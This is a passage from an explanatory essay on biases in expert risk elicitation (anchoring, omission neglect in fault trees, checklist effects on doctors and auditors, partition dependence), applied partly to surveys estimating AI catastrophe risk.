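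As of September 2024, the institute had not tried the examples on specialists or superforecasters. They might move much less than the public did, since most had already thought about the risks and were more used to working with probabilities. Some evidence suggests that reference numbers do not always matter much. *Forecasting the Results of Experiments* collected predictions of the results of three economics studies and randomly gave forecasters small or large reference values, which generally made little difference to their predictions. But those predictions were about ordinary quantities in studies whose designs forecasters could examine. Even if specialists moved only a thousandth as far as the public, their 6% would fall to well under 1%, so the effect on them is worth testing directly.

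### Private estimates and bounds

The easiest precaution is to have each assessor write down an estimate before seeing anyone else's. The manager would score the fryer before opening last year's register. She may still change her mind, but she will have two numbers and can ask herself what she learned that justifies the change.

The tournament began with private estimates of this kind. The specialists' estimate of the chance of extinction caused by AI by 2100 fell from 6% at the start to 3% at the end, and the superforecasters' fell from 0.5% to 0.38%. The gap shrank by about half in percentage points, but the specialists' figure was still about eight times the superforecasters', down from twelve times. Karger gives little weight to this convergence, partly because the forecasts were not independent and partly because the news about AI was changing. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential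 risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) concludes that four months of discussion did not materially move either side. Seeing other people's numbers evidently does not bring everyone to the middle, at least when they already hold strong views.

Another precaution follows from Tversky and Kahneman's account of narrow ranges. If people stay too close to their best guess, an organiser can ask for the lowest and highest plausible values first and the best guess last. *The effect of confidence interval construction on judgment accuracy* reports a test of this. One group gave a best guess, then a lower bound, an upper bound and their confidence that the truth lay between them. The other group gave the range and the confidence first. The order made no significant overall difference in eight out of nine tests, and giving the range first did not improve its calibration. Perhaps people form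 a best guess as soon as they read the question, so it acts as an anchor even if they state it last. An organiser can still use the bounds to see how unsure an expert is, but there is little reason to expect that asking for them first will make the estimate more accurate.

### The IDEA protocol

The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate) combines these precautions. A panel estimating the yearly chance of a carbon monoxide leak in the kitchen would use it as follows.

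1. **Investigate.** Each expert studies the question and the evidence alone, and privately gives a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value and a best guess. Say that the three best guesses are 1%, 2% and 12%.
2. **Discuss.** The organiser shows the panel all the estimates, without names. The experts compare their reasons, and it turns out that the one who said 12% had assumed the boiler was never serviced.
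3. **Estimate.** Each expert privately gives a second set of values. The best guesses are now 2%, 3% and 4%.
4. **Aggregate.** The organiser combines the second estimates mathematically, for instance by averaging them, which gives 3%. The panel does not have to agree.

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, use the protocol, which they describe as a modified Delphi process, to estimate how much AI adds to the risk of cyberattacks. They break an attack into steps and ask experts for a most likely value and a range for each step. They then fit a probability distribution to each expert's values, rather than averaging them, and draw from these distributions many times in a computer simulation so that the final figure reflects the experts' uncertainty. The simulation does not test whether the estimates are accurate, and Jackson, Raman and colleagues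 (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, still list the difficulty of getting well-calibrated estimates from experts among the obstacles to such models.

The discussion step is meant to spread information, and sometimes does. Karger recalls tournament exchanges in which one forecaster pointed out a key fact, and another admitted overlooking it and revised a forecast. But the same step shows every expert a set of numbers, any of which can act as an anchor. In the kitchen example, the expert who came down from 12% to 4% may have done so because of the boiler's service record, or because 12% looked odd next to 1% and 2%. The final figures would be the same in either case, and the narrower spread would make it look as if the experts had learned something. The Delphi study of 272 experts on AI risks is ambiguous in the same way, since its panellists saw the spread of ratings together with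 the comments.

An organiser could separate the two influences by showing half the panel only the reasons and the other half both the reasons and the numbers. If the second half converged more, the numbers would have caused the difference. Some of that extra convergence could still be sensible, because a colleague's estimate is evidence of what the colleague knows. To find out how much, the organiser would need to use questions with known answers and check whether seeing the numbers brought the experts closer to the truth or only closer to each other.

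## What happens to risks a list leaves out

The precautions against anchoring do not add missing risks to a list, but assessors can still allow for those risks through the catch-all category, "all other problems". People who assign too little probability to that category show omission neglect, which means giving too little weight to possibilities a list leaves out.

### A car that will not start

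In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) measured omission neglect with a tree diagram of reasons a car might not start. The full tree had six named branches, such as the battery and the fuel system, and a seventh for all other problems. College students imagined 100 trips delayed by a car that would not start, and estimated how many of the delays each branch caused. Two other groups saw trees with three of the named branches missing. Everyone's instructions included a warning that the named categories "probably don't cover all possibilities".

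Someone who sees a shorter tree should count the missing causes under "all other problems". Students with the full tree attributed 39 delays in 100 to the starting system, the ignition system and mischief, and 7.8 to "all other problems". Students whose tree lacked those three branches should therefore have put 46.8 delays under "all other problems", but they put 14.0 there.

Slovic and colleagues later published the averages below, along with those of professional mechanics with about 15 years' experience. The last two rows are calculated from the full-tree answers.

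| Delays per 100 | Students, full tree | Students, without starting, ignition, mischief | Students, without battery, fuel, engine | Mechanics, full tree | Mechanics, without starting, ignition, mischief |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 93 | 29 | 26 | 13 | 16 |
| Battery | 26.4 | 43.2 | – | 41.0 | 48.3 |
| Starting system | 19.5 | – | 35.7 | 10.8 | – |
| Fuel system | 19.3 | 30.9 | – | 9.6 | about 23 |
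| Ignition system | 14.4 | – | 34.3 | 24.8 | – |
| Other engine problems | 7.6 | 11.6 | – | 5.1 | 7.3 |
| Mischief | 5.1 | – | 7.3 | 2.5 | – |
| **All other problems** | **7.8** | **14.0** | **22.7** | **6.0** | **21.5** |
| All other problems, if people corrected fully | – | 46.8 | 61.1 | – | 44.1 |
| All other problems, if people forgot the missing causes | – | 12.8 | 16.7 | – | 9.7 |

On the tree without the starting, ignition and mischief branches, students moved 6.2 of the 39 missing points, or about 16%, into "all other problems". Even that overstates how much they corrected, because a student who had completely forgotten the missing causes would still scale up the remaining answers to total 100, raising "all other problems" to 7.8 / 61.1, or 12.8%. The same scaling gives 43.2% for the battery, 31.6% for the fuel system and 12.4% for the engine, all close to what the students wrote,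 so they answered almost as if the missing causes did not exist.

The mechanics moved 15.5 of the 38.1 missing points, or about 41%, to "all other problems". Slovic and colleagues concluded that the mechanics were "almost as insensitive as lay persons" to the deletions. That seems harsh, since the mechanics moved more than twice the share that students did with the same tree. But only 16 mechanics saw the short tree and 13 saw the full one. If two of the 16 had written 60 for "all other problems" and the other 14 had averaged 16, the group average would still be 21.5, but the typical mechanic would have moved only about a quarter of the missing points. The figures are therefore poor evidence of how mechanics compare with students, though they are reasonable evidence that mechanics corrected too little.

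A second study replicated the students' result. Its participants also estimated how likely a car was to fail to start for any reason, and those who saw a shortened tree gave lower estimates than those who saw the full one. This difference matters more for risk assessment than the division of the 100 points, because organisations base safety spending partly on how dangerous the whole system looks.

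The experiment shows that the two sets of answers are inconsistent, but not which set is more accurate. The figure of 46.8 is correct only if the full-tree answers are, and students may have given the starter motor too many points just because it had its own branch.

The catch-all category matters most when the named risks are tiny. Slovic and colleagues quote the physicist John Holdren, who argued in 1976 that a reactor safety analysis is so likely to contain a serious error that a very small calculated probability of an accident means nothing. Suppose the named branches of a reactor's fault tree add up to a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of an accident each year, and there is a 1% chance that the analysts missed a route that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing an accident each year. The possible missing route adds 0.01 × 0.001, or 1 in 100,000, to the yearly probability, ten times the total for the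 named branches.

### Why "all other problems" gets so little

The students may have had a sensible reason for keeping the catch-all small. A diagram of the causes of a breakdown presumably includes the important ones, so a reader can infer that any missing cause is rare. Russo and Kolzow (1994) called this explanation "credibility" and tested it alongside ambiguity and availability in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*.

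A cause is ambiguous if it fits more than one branch. A corroded cable between the battery and the starter motor could go under the battery or the starting system, so someone whose tree has no branch for the starting system may remember the cable but count it under the battery. If availability is the explanation, the missing causes never came to mind, or came to mind less easily than the listed ones.

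Russo and Kolzow varied how credible the story behind the fault tree was, and separately observed which causes people could generate and how they sorted causes into categories. Availability was a broad threat to the estimates. Ambiguity made the estimates worse where the tree's designer could not remove it. Credibility explained none of the shortfall, even though participants had clear ideas about what makes a fault tree credible.

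The result on credibility rules out the best excuse for the students' answers, which is that they trusted the diagram. It may not fully apply at work, where an assessor could trust a published standard much more than a student trusts an experimenter's diagram. The manager may reasonably think that the people who wrote her checklist knew more about kitchens than she does.

Support theory, which Amos Tversky and the psychologist Derek Koehler proposed in 1994, puts omission neglect into a formula. According to the theory, people attach probabilities to descriptions of events and not to the events themselves. Each description has some amount of support, which is the strength of the evidence it brings to mind. The judged probability that A is true rather than B is

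P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)),

where s stands for support. If A covers two separate possibilities, A₁ and A₂, then

s(A) ≤ s(A₁ or A₂) ≤ s(A₁) + s(A₂).

Spelling out what a broad description covers, which psychologists call unpacking, tends to increase its support. Asking people to judge each part separately tends to increase it further.

Say the manager is considering what might close her kitchen for a day next year. A fire has a support of 4, a power cut 3, a burst pipe 3, and "all other problems" 1, so she gives other problems a probability of 1/11, or 9%. Then an inspector asks her about food poisoning (1.5), an infestation (1), carbon monoxide (0.5) and anything else (0.5). Their support adds up to 3.5, so the same set of problems now gets a probability of 3.5/13.5, or 26%, though the kitchen hasn't changed.

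The theory also gives a measure of how little the students' catch-all grew. If we treat the full-tree answers as measures of support, the battery, fuel system and engine together have 53.3. For "all other problems" to get 14% beside them, it needs a support of about 8.7. It had 7.8 when the tree showed starting, ignition and mischief separately, so absorbing these three major causes added less than one point, although their support totaled 39 when they had their own branches.

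Two more results from the car experiments fit the inequalities. Adding detail under a branch made little difference, and people who saw only the name of a branch could estimate how troublesome it would look with its details filled in. But when the researchers divided one branch into two, people blamed the same problems for about 30% more failures. Some of that increase may instead come from people's tendency to spread their points evenly over the categories they see. The results are encouraging for checklist writers because a bare heading had most of the effect of a detailed one, at least for familiar faults.

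Unpacking, like any discussion of a remote hazard, can also push estimates too high. Slovic and colleagues imagine an engineer who tries to reassure the public about burying nuclear waste in salt by explaining why each possible leak is improbable. His listeners leave thinking they had never realised so many things could go wrong. Support theory predicts this reaction, but it does not establish whether they judged the danger more accurately before or after the talk.

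### Seventeen causes of breathlessness

Medical diagnosis is a better test because the researcher knows the right answer. In *Differential diagnosis checklists reduce diagnostic error differentially*, Kämmer, Schauber and colleagues (2021) gave 90 fourth-year medical students in Berlin six simulated patients who were short of breath. For each patient, students watched a 30-second video of an actor, ordered any of 30 tests, read or listened to the results, and entered a diagnosis and a confidence rating from 10 to 100. Three doctors marked the diagnoses without knowing which group each student was in.

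Thirty students simply gave a diagnosis. Another 31 had to write down every diagnosis they considered and rank them. The remaining 29 did the same but also received an alphabetical list of 17 possible causes of breathlessness. Each of the list's two versions contained the right diagnosis for three of the patients but not for the other three. The researchers warned students that the right diagnosis might not be on it.

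| | No list | Writing down alternatives | List with the right diagnosis | List without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct final diagnosis | 49% | 53% | 75% | 43% |
| Right diagnosis among those written down | – | 69% | 89% | 66% |
| Average confidence | 59 | 65 | 73 | 68 |
| Minutes per patient | 2:59 | 3:28 | 3:52 | 4:20 |
| Tests ordered | 24.1 | 22.0 | 23.1 | 23.4 |

After adjusting for the difficulty of the cases, Kämmer and colleagues estimated that a list containing the right answer raised accuracy by 23 percentage points compared with no list (95% confidence interval 11 to 34). A list without the right answer lowered accuracy by an estimated 3 points, but the interval ran from a loss of 15 to a gain of 9, so the experiment doesn't show whether such a list does harm. It included only 87 cases of this kind, and the researchers had chosen the number of students to detect a large effect.

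If the raw percentages are taken at face value, a list could miss the right diagnosis in four cases out of five and students would still do about as well with it as without it. When a list contains the right diagnosis in a proportion p of cases, students who use it will be right in a proportion 0.75p + 0.43(1 − p), which exceeds the 0.49 they achieve without it once p is above about 0.19. Hospitals can surely write more complete lists than that for breathlessness. For a novel hazard, p is zero, so there is no gain to offset whatever harm the list does.

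When the list lacked the right diagnosis, students still wrote it down 66% of the time, nearly as often as students who were told to write but had no list. Reading 17 wrong answers did not noticeably stop them from thinking of the right one. If the list did any harm, it was probably at the next step, when they had to choose between a diagnosis they had thought of themselves and several that someone else had chosen to list.

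The instruction to write down alternatives had little effect by itself. Students who followed it considered between three and four diagnoses on average, and a list of 17 diagnoses did not noticeably increase that number. Kämmer and colleagues suggest that the instruction may have been too vague, since it did not tell students how to come up with alternatives. The patients were also textbook cases, which may have given students little reason to consider other diagnoses.

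### Auditors and red flags

The students had four years of training and no practice of their own. Auditors, who check companies' accounts, are experienced professionals and use lists constantly. Many firms give them questionnaires about "red flags", or warning signs of fraud, such as weak accounting controls or an employee's extravagant lifestyle.

*An Experimental Examination of the Effects of Fraud Specialist and Audit Mindsets* (Chui, 2010) describes an experiment, published by Pincus in 1989, in which 137 auditors studied a client's background and accounts and rated the risk of fraud. Some auditors had a case with fraud and others had one without, and in each group some used a questionnaire and some did not. Chui reports that the questionnaire made no significant difference in the fraud case, but that auditors who used it in the case without fraud rated the risk higher than those who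 did not.

van Rinsum, Maas and Stolker (2013), in *Disclosure Checklists and Bias in Audit Judgments*, summarise the fraud case differently, saying that auditors with the questionnaire were less likely to identify the fraud. The two accounts conflict on whether it did harm, but on neither account did it help anyone catch the fraud.

A 2004 experiment by Asare and Wright, which Chui also describes, gives stronger evidence that lists can do harm. They gave 69 auditors from three major firms a case modelled on Bausch and Lomb, an eye-care company that had recorded fictitious sales in 1993. Auditors who used a risk questionnaire rated the risk of fraud lower than those who worked without one. The auditors also planned further checks. Those given a standard programme of audit steps produced less effective plans than those without one, judged against the plans of a panel of fraud specialists.

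Omission neglect is one possible reason for the low ratings. Another is dilution, in which irrelevant information weakens the effect of relevant information on a judgement. A long list can therefore lower ratings even when it includes the warning sign. Chui cites a 1986 survey by Albrecht and Romney, who asked audit partners about 87 red flags and found that only about a third of the flags helped to predict fraud. An auditor who works through a questionnaire like that may tick three alarming items and dozens of harmless ones, and come away thinking the company is mostly healthy. In *The impact of decision aid use on the dilution effect*, Wood found that irrelevant information lowered senior auditors' fraud ratings more when they were using a decision aid than when they were not.

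An experiment by Van Rinsum and colleagues comes closer to omission neglect. They asked 55 experienced auditors at one of the four largest audit firms to judge a company's accounting methods, which flattered its profits without breaking any explicit rule. Half of the auditors first completed a checklist of required disclosures, all of which the company had made. The checklist didn't cover whether the methods were appropriate, and complete disclosure had no bearing on that, but the auditors who had completed it judged the methods more leniently. The difference was larger when the company's management had hired the auditor than when an independent committee had.

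The methods in the case were legal, so a lenient auditor was not necessarily wrong, but a clean result on one question should not have changed the answer to another. The kitchen manager could make the same mistake if she ticked every item on a hygiene checklist and then worried less about the boiler, which the checklist does not cover.

### Lists that helped professionals

In some studies, however, questionnaires and checklists helped auditors. Van Rinsum and colleagues cite Bierstaker and Thibodeau, who found in 2006 that auditors with a questionnaire about a company's internal controls identified more weaknesses than auditors without one. They also cite a 1996 study by Bonner, Libby and Nelson, in which a checklist that helped auditors recall what they already knew improved their probability estimates.

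The difference may lie partly in the task. A list is good for finding weaknesses in controls because that means collecting many separate items. Rating the risk of fraud requires combining many clues into one judgement, and a list doesn't show how to weigh them. Consistent with this, Eining, Jones and Loebbecke (1997), in *Reliance on Decision Aids*, found that auditors who used a statistical model, which did the weighing for them, distinguished between levels of fraud risk better than auditors who used a checklist or had no aid. Auditors who used an interactive expert system did better still.

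In *Why verifying diagnostic decisions with a checklist can help*, Sibbald, de Bruin and colleagues (2015) had 16 cardiology residents interpret 12 electrocardiograms (tracings of the heart's electrical activity) and then check their own interpretations. For half of the tracings, the residents used a six-item checklist covering features such as the rate, the rhythm and signs of poor blood supply. For the other half, they were told only to check. They initially made about 1.5 errors per tracing, and corrected 0.27 errors per tracing with the checklist and 0.04 without it.

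The researchers also tracked the residents' eyes. With the checklist, residents spent 32 seconds checking instead of 21 and looked at 65% of the areas of the tracing instead of 55%. Sibbald and colleagues acknowledge that the extra time may explain the whole benefit, but a list is still useful if it makes people look for longer. In their earlier study, doctors who used a checklist to check a diagnosis of a simulated heart patient found errors only if they could examine the patient again. The researchers also report that more expert doctors gain less in absolute terms, since they have fewer errors to correct.

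With Sibbald's checklist, a doctor following the instruction "check the rhythm" may find a disturbance that the writer of the list never thought of, whereas the Berlin checklist gives her 17 diagnoses to consider. The kitchen equivalents are "look at everything that burns fuel, and at where the fumes go" and "fire, scalds, slips". Following the first, the manager would probably discover the blocked flue, even if nobody had written down carbon monoxide. But somebody still has to know where to look. Sibbald and colleagues think that their kind of checklist suits only tasks whose key variables are known in advance, and they give a patient with general fatigue as an example of a case it would not suit.

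There is little evidence from working hospitals. Abimanyi-Ochom, Bohingamu Mudiyanselage and colleagues (2019), in *Strategies to reduce diagnostic errors*, reviewed 26 studies of interventions with real patients. In one, researchers tried checklists for particular symptoms in an emergency department and concluded that the checklists were useful because they suggested additional diagnoses. The study had 15 participants, who were not randomly assigned.

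### Neglect, harm and false confidence

The car experiments support the claims that assessors attend mainly to what is on a list and do not correct for what it omits, but the Berlin students thought of unlisted diagnoses about as often as people without a list. The difference may lie in the tasks, since the Berlin students had to produce possible answers, while the people with the fault tree had to divide 100 points among the answers in front of them. Perhaps people can think of unlisted causes when asked to, but otherwise mostly don't. If so, a manager who only scores the risks on last year's register will probably overlook risks it omits, as the people with the fault tree did.

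There is less evidence that an incomplete list makes people's answers worse than having no list. The loss in Berlin could easily be due to chance. Of the experiments with auditors, only Asare and Wright's clearly shows harm, and dilution could explain its low fraud ratings.

There is better evidence that a list can create false confidence. People who saw a shortened fault tree thought the car was more reliable, and auditors who had completed an irrelevant checklist judged the accounts more leniently. In Berlin, students whose list lacked the right diagnosis were about 10 points more confident than students without a list (interval 3 to 17), although they were right no more often. If the confidence ratings are read as percentages, students without a list were overconfident by 10 points (59% confidence against 49% correct), and those whose list lacked the right diagnosis were overconfident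 by 25 (68% against 43%).

Part of that rise probably came from writing down alternatives. Students who did this without a list were about 6 points more confident than those who did not, though that difference could be chance. The list itself may have added only about 4 points. Kämmer and colleagues note that receiving advice generally makes people more confident, and a list is a form of advice.

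Warning people is unlikely to solve this problem. The students in both the car study and the Berlin study knew that their lists might be incomplete. In a study described by Slovic and colleagues, people judged which of two causes of death was more common and gave the odds that they were right. When they gave odds of 100 to 1, they were right 73% of the time. Another group first heard a 20-minute lecture on probability and on matching odds to knowledge, but did only somewhat better. When this group gave odds of 50 to 1 or more, they were right 83% of the time and should have been right at least 98% of the time.

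False confidence would do the most damage if it made people stop looking. That did not happen in Berlin, where students with a list ordered about as many tests as the others and spent longer on each patient. But those students could not ask anyone for a second opinion. Asare and Wright found that auditors who rated the risk of fraud higher were more likely to want to consult a fraud specialist. If a questionnaire lowers the rating, as it did in their experiment, the auditor is less likely to consult a specialist who might notice what the questionnaire left out.

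## How the choice of categories changes the probabilities

In the car experiment, some people saw a tree with branches missing, but estimates can also change when two lists cover the same possibilities and divide them differently. Suppose an insurer asks the restaurant manager what will cause her next closure. One version of the form has two boxes, "fire" and "anything else". Another has five: "fire", "flood", "power cut", "infestation" and "anything else". Both cover everything, so she should give fire the same probability on each. But if she has no idea, she may well write 50% on the first form and 20% on the second.

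Partition dependence is the change in judged probabilities when the same possibilities are divided into categories differently. Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, proposed that a typical assessor starts by giving each of n categories an equal probability of 1/n, called the ignorance prior, and then adjusts too little for what she knows. This resembles anchoring, except that the layout of the form supplies the starting number, so nobody has to show her one.

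Fox and Clemen found the bias in five studies, both for separate events and for continuous quantities. People who knew more about the subject showed less of it. Decision analysts design such questions for companies and governments, and leading experts in the field showed the bias too. Analysts usually choose the categories themselves, so two competent analysts could choose differently and get different probabilities from the same expert.

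### The hottest day of the week

In 2003, Craig Fox and Yuval Rottenstreich showed that wording alone can change the categories people have in mind. They asked some people how likely it was that Sunday would be hotter than every other day next week, which suggests two possibilities, that it will or it won't. They asked others about the same event by asking how likely it was that the hottest day of the week would be Sunday, which suggests seven possibilities. Over three questions of this kind, 49% of the answers to the many-way wording matched the equal share for that wording (one in seven for the Sunday question), compared with 19% of the answers to the two-way wording.

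Ding and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty*, repeated four of the 2003 experiments with 603 Americans, after reviewers had approved their plan. They gave 300 people the two-way wording for every question and 303 people the many-way wording. The fourth question below asked about outcomes that made up five of the seven possibilities, so the many-way wording should raise estimates there.

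| Question | Equal share, two-way | Equal share, many-way | Median answer, two-way | Median answer, many-way | Mean answer, two-way | Mean answer, many-way |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weather, one of seven | 50% | 14% | 23.75% | 15% | 31.9% | 26.7% |
| Sports, one of seven | 50% | 14% | 20% | 15% | 27.7% | 25.1% |
| Share price, one of thirty | 50% | 3% | 10% | 5% | 19.8% | 18.0% |
| Weather, five of seven | 50% | 71% | 60% | 71% | 56.8% | 66.9% |
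| Job offer, one of ten | 50% | 10% | 70% | 50% | 59.9% | 47.5% |

All five medians moved in the predicted direction. The difference for the share price could easily be chance, and the difference for sports was significant on one statistical test but not on another. The five-of-seven question rules out that mentioning a whole class of outcomes simply makes people give lower numbers. The job question matters most for risk assessment, because the wording changed people's answers even though they had some evidence about the candidate, an excerpt from a recommendation letter.

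Ding and Feldman found no effect of wording on whether people chose $10 for certain or a bet that paid $50 if IBM's share price rose the most that day among the thirty companies in the Dow Jones index. In the original 2003 study, 23% of people given the two-way wording took the bet, compared with 11% of those given the many-way wording. In the replication, the figures were 21% and 24%. Only the job question shifted estimates about as much as it had in the original study.

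The replicators called their replication mostly successful because three of the four experiments replicated, though they decided only after seeing the data how to count an experiment with three questions. They suggest that partitions matter more in everyday judgements than in financial ones. That is possible, but both of their financial items were about the same share index, so the weaker effect may be due to those particular items.

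A third of the people who got the two-way version of the first weather question ignored the wording and still answered within five points of 1/7, presumably because everyone knows a week has seven days. A scale of harm has no natural number of categories, so people may depend more on the number the designer picked.

### Divided categories and missing ones

Partition dependence and omission neglect are easy to confuse, since both make probabilities depend on a list. The students with the shortened fault tree neglected causes that no longer had a branch. The insurer's two forms cover the same causes. Flood has its own box on one form and belongs to "anything else" on the other, and the manager may be thinking of floods in either case. Support theory would explain a change in the probabilities by the additional causes that a longer list brings to mind, but partition dependence could occur even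 if the longer list brought no new causes to mind.

Fox and Clemen argue that the usual explanations of the fault-tree result, including availability and ambiguous categories, cannot fully account for partition dependence. Partition dependence may explain some of the fault-tree result, but the students must also have neglected the missing causes. If they had divided the probability equally among the full tree's seven branches, "all other problems" and the three branches that the researchers later removed would have received 4/7, or 57%. On the short tree, "all other problems" was one of four branches, so its equal share was 25%. Partition dependence could therefore lower the figure by at most 32 points, and only if the students ignored everything they knew about cars. The figure fell by 33 points, from 46.8 to 14.0, and the students clearly used what they knew, because they gave the battery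 43 points and other engine problems 12.

### A formula for the pull of equal shares

Clemen and Ulu (2008), in *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables*, describe a judged probability as a mixture of the assessor's support for an event and an equal share. In simplified form,

judged p = w × (1/n) + (1 − w) × believed p,

where n is the number of categories and w, between 0 and 1, is the weight on equal shares. An assessor with w = 0 reports what she believes, and one with w = 1 divides her points evenly whatever she believes.

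An expert who thinks a catastrophe almost impossible has a believed probability close to zero. If w is 0.25 and "catastrophic" is one of five levels of harm, she reports 0.25 × 1/5, or 5%. With the same opinion, she reports 0.25 × 1/2, or 12.5%, if the only levels are "catastrophic" and "not catastrophic", and 2.5% if there are ten levels.

With five levels, the equal share in the formula is 20%, so the format raises any belief below 20% and lowers any belief above it. A belief of 1% becomes 5.75%, nearly six times as high, whereas a belief of 18% becomes 18.5%. The distortion therefore matters most when risk assessors ask about rare disasters.

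Changing the number of categories from n to m changes the answer by w × (1/m − 1/n), whatever the person believes, so comparing groups that saw different numbers of categories gives an estimate of w. The mean answers in Ding and Feldman's experiment give a w of 0.15 for the first weather question, 0.08 for sports, 0.04 for the share price, 0.47 for the five-of-seven question and 0.31 for the job offer. A value of 0.25 is therefore plausible, but so is a value near zero, and a w estimated for one question should not be used for another without checking.

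### Two hundred and seventy-two experts and five levels of harm

The Delphi study of AI risks by Saeri and colleagues used a format of this kind. The panel had 272 experts from 37 countries, of whom 214 completed all three rounds. Each expert had at least two years of relevant work or three substantial contributions to research or policy on AI risk. Experts rated severity only for risks within their expertise, which on average covered about eight of the 24 risks. The number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency.

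The MIT AI Risk Repository groups the 24 risks into seven domains. Two of them, "socioeconomic and environmental harm" and "AI system safety, failures and limitations", contain six risks each. The other five, which include misinformation and privacy, contain two or three each. Saeri and colleagues chose this taxonomy partly because its compilers designed it to cover everything without overlaps, but they acknowledge that its categories overlap in practice. For example, an AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon could belong under "dangerous capabilities" or "weapons and cyberattacks".

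Experts divided their 100 points among five levels of harm that could occur in the following five years: negligible, minor, substantial, severe and catastrophic. A catastrophe meant more than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or something comparable in another area, such as the global collapse of democracy. The experts did this once for a "business as usual" scenario, in which organisations and governments add no new measures against AI risks, and once for a "pragmatic mitigations" scenario, in which they make cost-effective efforts to reduce them.

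Under business as usual, the experts' average probability of catastrophe was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. With mitigations, it stayed above 10% for five: dangerous capabilities (12%), weapons and cyberattacks (12%), environmental harm (12%), inequality and unemployment (11%), and power centralisation (11%). Even with mitigations, it was at least 5% for all 24 risks.

The experts also rated who was exposed to each risk and who should deal with it. They considered users and the general public the most vulnerable, and assigned most of the responsibility to governments, regulators, standards bodies and the developers of general-purpose AI.

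The experts did not divide the 100 points among the 24 categories, so the length of the list could not have pulled the severity ratings towards 1/24. The length did matter when the experts each picked up to three risks that concerned them most. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8% of the experts. "Disinformation and influence" got 22.1% and "loss of consensus reality", which concerns AI-generated misinformation and filter bubbles, got 21.6%. If the taxonomy had combined these two, the merged category would have got up to 43.7%, depending on how many experts had chosen both, and might have come first by a wide margin. Combining categories could therefore change the ranking without any psychological bias.

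### What five levels could have added

None of the 24 risks falls below 5%, which is the probability the formula gives for experts who think catastrophe nearly impossible and have a w of 0.25. The table applies the same w to the five risks that the experts rated most severe under business as usual, and to risks at the 10% and 5% thresholds. The last two columns are hypothetical.

| Risk | Average probability of catastrophe | 95% interval | Belief that would produce it if w = 0.25 | Average on a two-level scale if w = 0.25 |
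|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% | 22.0% | 29.0% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% | 21.3% | 28.5% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% | 17.3% | 25.5% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% | 15.5% | 24.1% |
| False information | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% | 10.4% | 20.3% |
| A risk at the 10% line | 10% | – | 6.7% | 17.5% |
| A risk at the 5% line | 5% | – | 0% | 12.5% |

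These calculations show only what the format could produce, because nobody has measured w for these experts. It could be zero, in which case the averages are what the experts believe. For a risk rated at 5%, w could not be much above 0.25, because the probability the experts believed would then have to be negative.

Even with a w of 0.25, the format would hardly change the figures for the most serious risks, which are already close to 20%. It would mainly affect the claim that every risk has at least a 5% chance of ending in catastrophe, and the number of risks above 10%. It would also make mitigations look less effective. The average for competitive dynamics (a race between developers or states) fell by more than half, from 16.6% to 7%, while the beliefs behind those figures would have fallen by more than four-fifths, from 15.5% to 2.7%.

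The format can change the order of the risks only if w differs between them. It probably does, because Fox and Clemen found that the bias shrinks with knowledge, and even a specialist knows less about misaligned AI than about fraud, which has a record of past cases. Suppose experts believe that a familiar risk has an 8% chance of catastrophe and an unfamiliar one 4%. If w is 0.1 for the first and 0.5 for the second, they would report 9.2% and 12%, ranking the less likely catastrophe higher.

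Some of the experts' comments are evidence against a strong pull towards equal shares. One expert on discrimination put 70 points on substantial harm, 30 on severe harm and none on catastrophe. Another, on disinformation, gave the two lowest levels 0.1% each. But an average can hide large differences between experts. If a quarter of them gave every level 20 points and the rest gave catastrophe none, the average for catastrophe would be 5%.

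Forecasting tournaments provide another reason for doubt. Saeri and colleagues cite tournament estimates of between 0.01% and 0.35% for an AI catastrophe by 2030. A forecaster who thinks of such a question as having two possible answers, and has a w of 0.25, would say at least 12.5%. To give estimates as low as those cited, the tournament forecasters must have had a w of less than 0.01. However, they were writing down a single number, while the Delphi experts were dividing 100 points among five boxes. *Partition Dependence in Decision Analysis, Resource Allocation, and Consumer Choice* (Fox, Bardolet and Lieb, 2005) reports a bias towards even division in a range of tasks like the Delphi experts', in which people allocate money, choices or belief over a fixed set of options.

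The tournaments also defined a catastrophe as 800 million deaths rather than 1 million, and had no alternative threshold in dollars. A simpler explanation for the high Delphi figures may therefore be that the experts believed them. Losses of $100 billion are not unusual for the world economy. Saeri and colleagues raised the threshold from $10 billion to $100 billion because some of the risks already cause more than $10 billion in damage every year. One expert on false information seems to have added up losses over the five years, so that scams costing $20 billion a year would count as a catastrophe. Someone who reads the scale that way could sincerely consider a catastrophe likely.

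### How the researchers defend the scale

Saeri and colleagues say that their figures summarise what experts believe and are not calibrated frequencies. They use 10% as a reference level for comparing risks, not as an objective threshold, and warn that small changes to the definitions could move a risk across it. The figures also don't show that at least one of the 18 catastrophes is very likely, because the experts did not estimate that probability and the catastrophes are probably correlated.

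They chose five levels to limit mental effort, and pilot-tested the scale with six experts who thought aloud while using it. A sixth level would have closed the gap between "severe" losses, which stop at $10 billion, and "catastrophic" ones, which start at $100 billion, but they judged that it was not worth the extra effort. With a w of 0.25, a sixth level would have lowered the average probability for catastrophe by less than one percentage point, so leaving it out made little difference as far as partition dependence is concerned.

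Which levels a designer splits matters more. Three of the five levels cover outcomes with fewer than 100 deaths. If the researchers had merged those three, catastrophe would have been one level out of three, or if they had split catastrophe at 100 million deaths, two levels out of six. Either way, its equal share would have been a third, and an expert who thought it nearly impossible, with a w of 0.25, would have given it 8.3% instead of 5%.

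The study's limitations section mentions framing effects, along with reasons the beliefs themselves may be too high. The panelists were risk specialists without a record of accurate forecasting, some had nominated themselves, and they rated the areas they worked in. Showing them the other experts' answers between rounds would not remove a bias that came from the scale, because everyone used the same five levels. A larger panel would not remove it either, since averaging cancels errors only when they differ from person to person.

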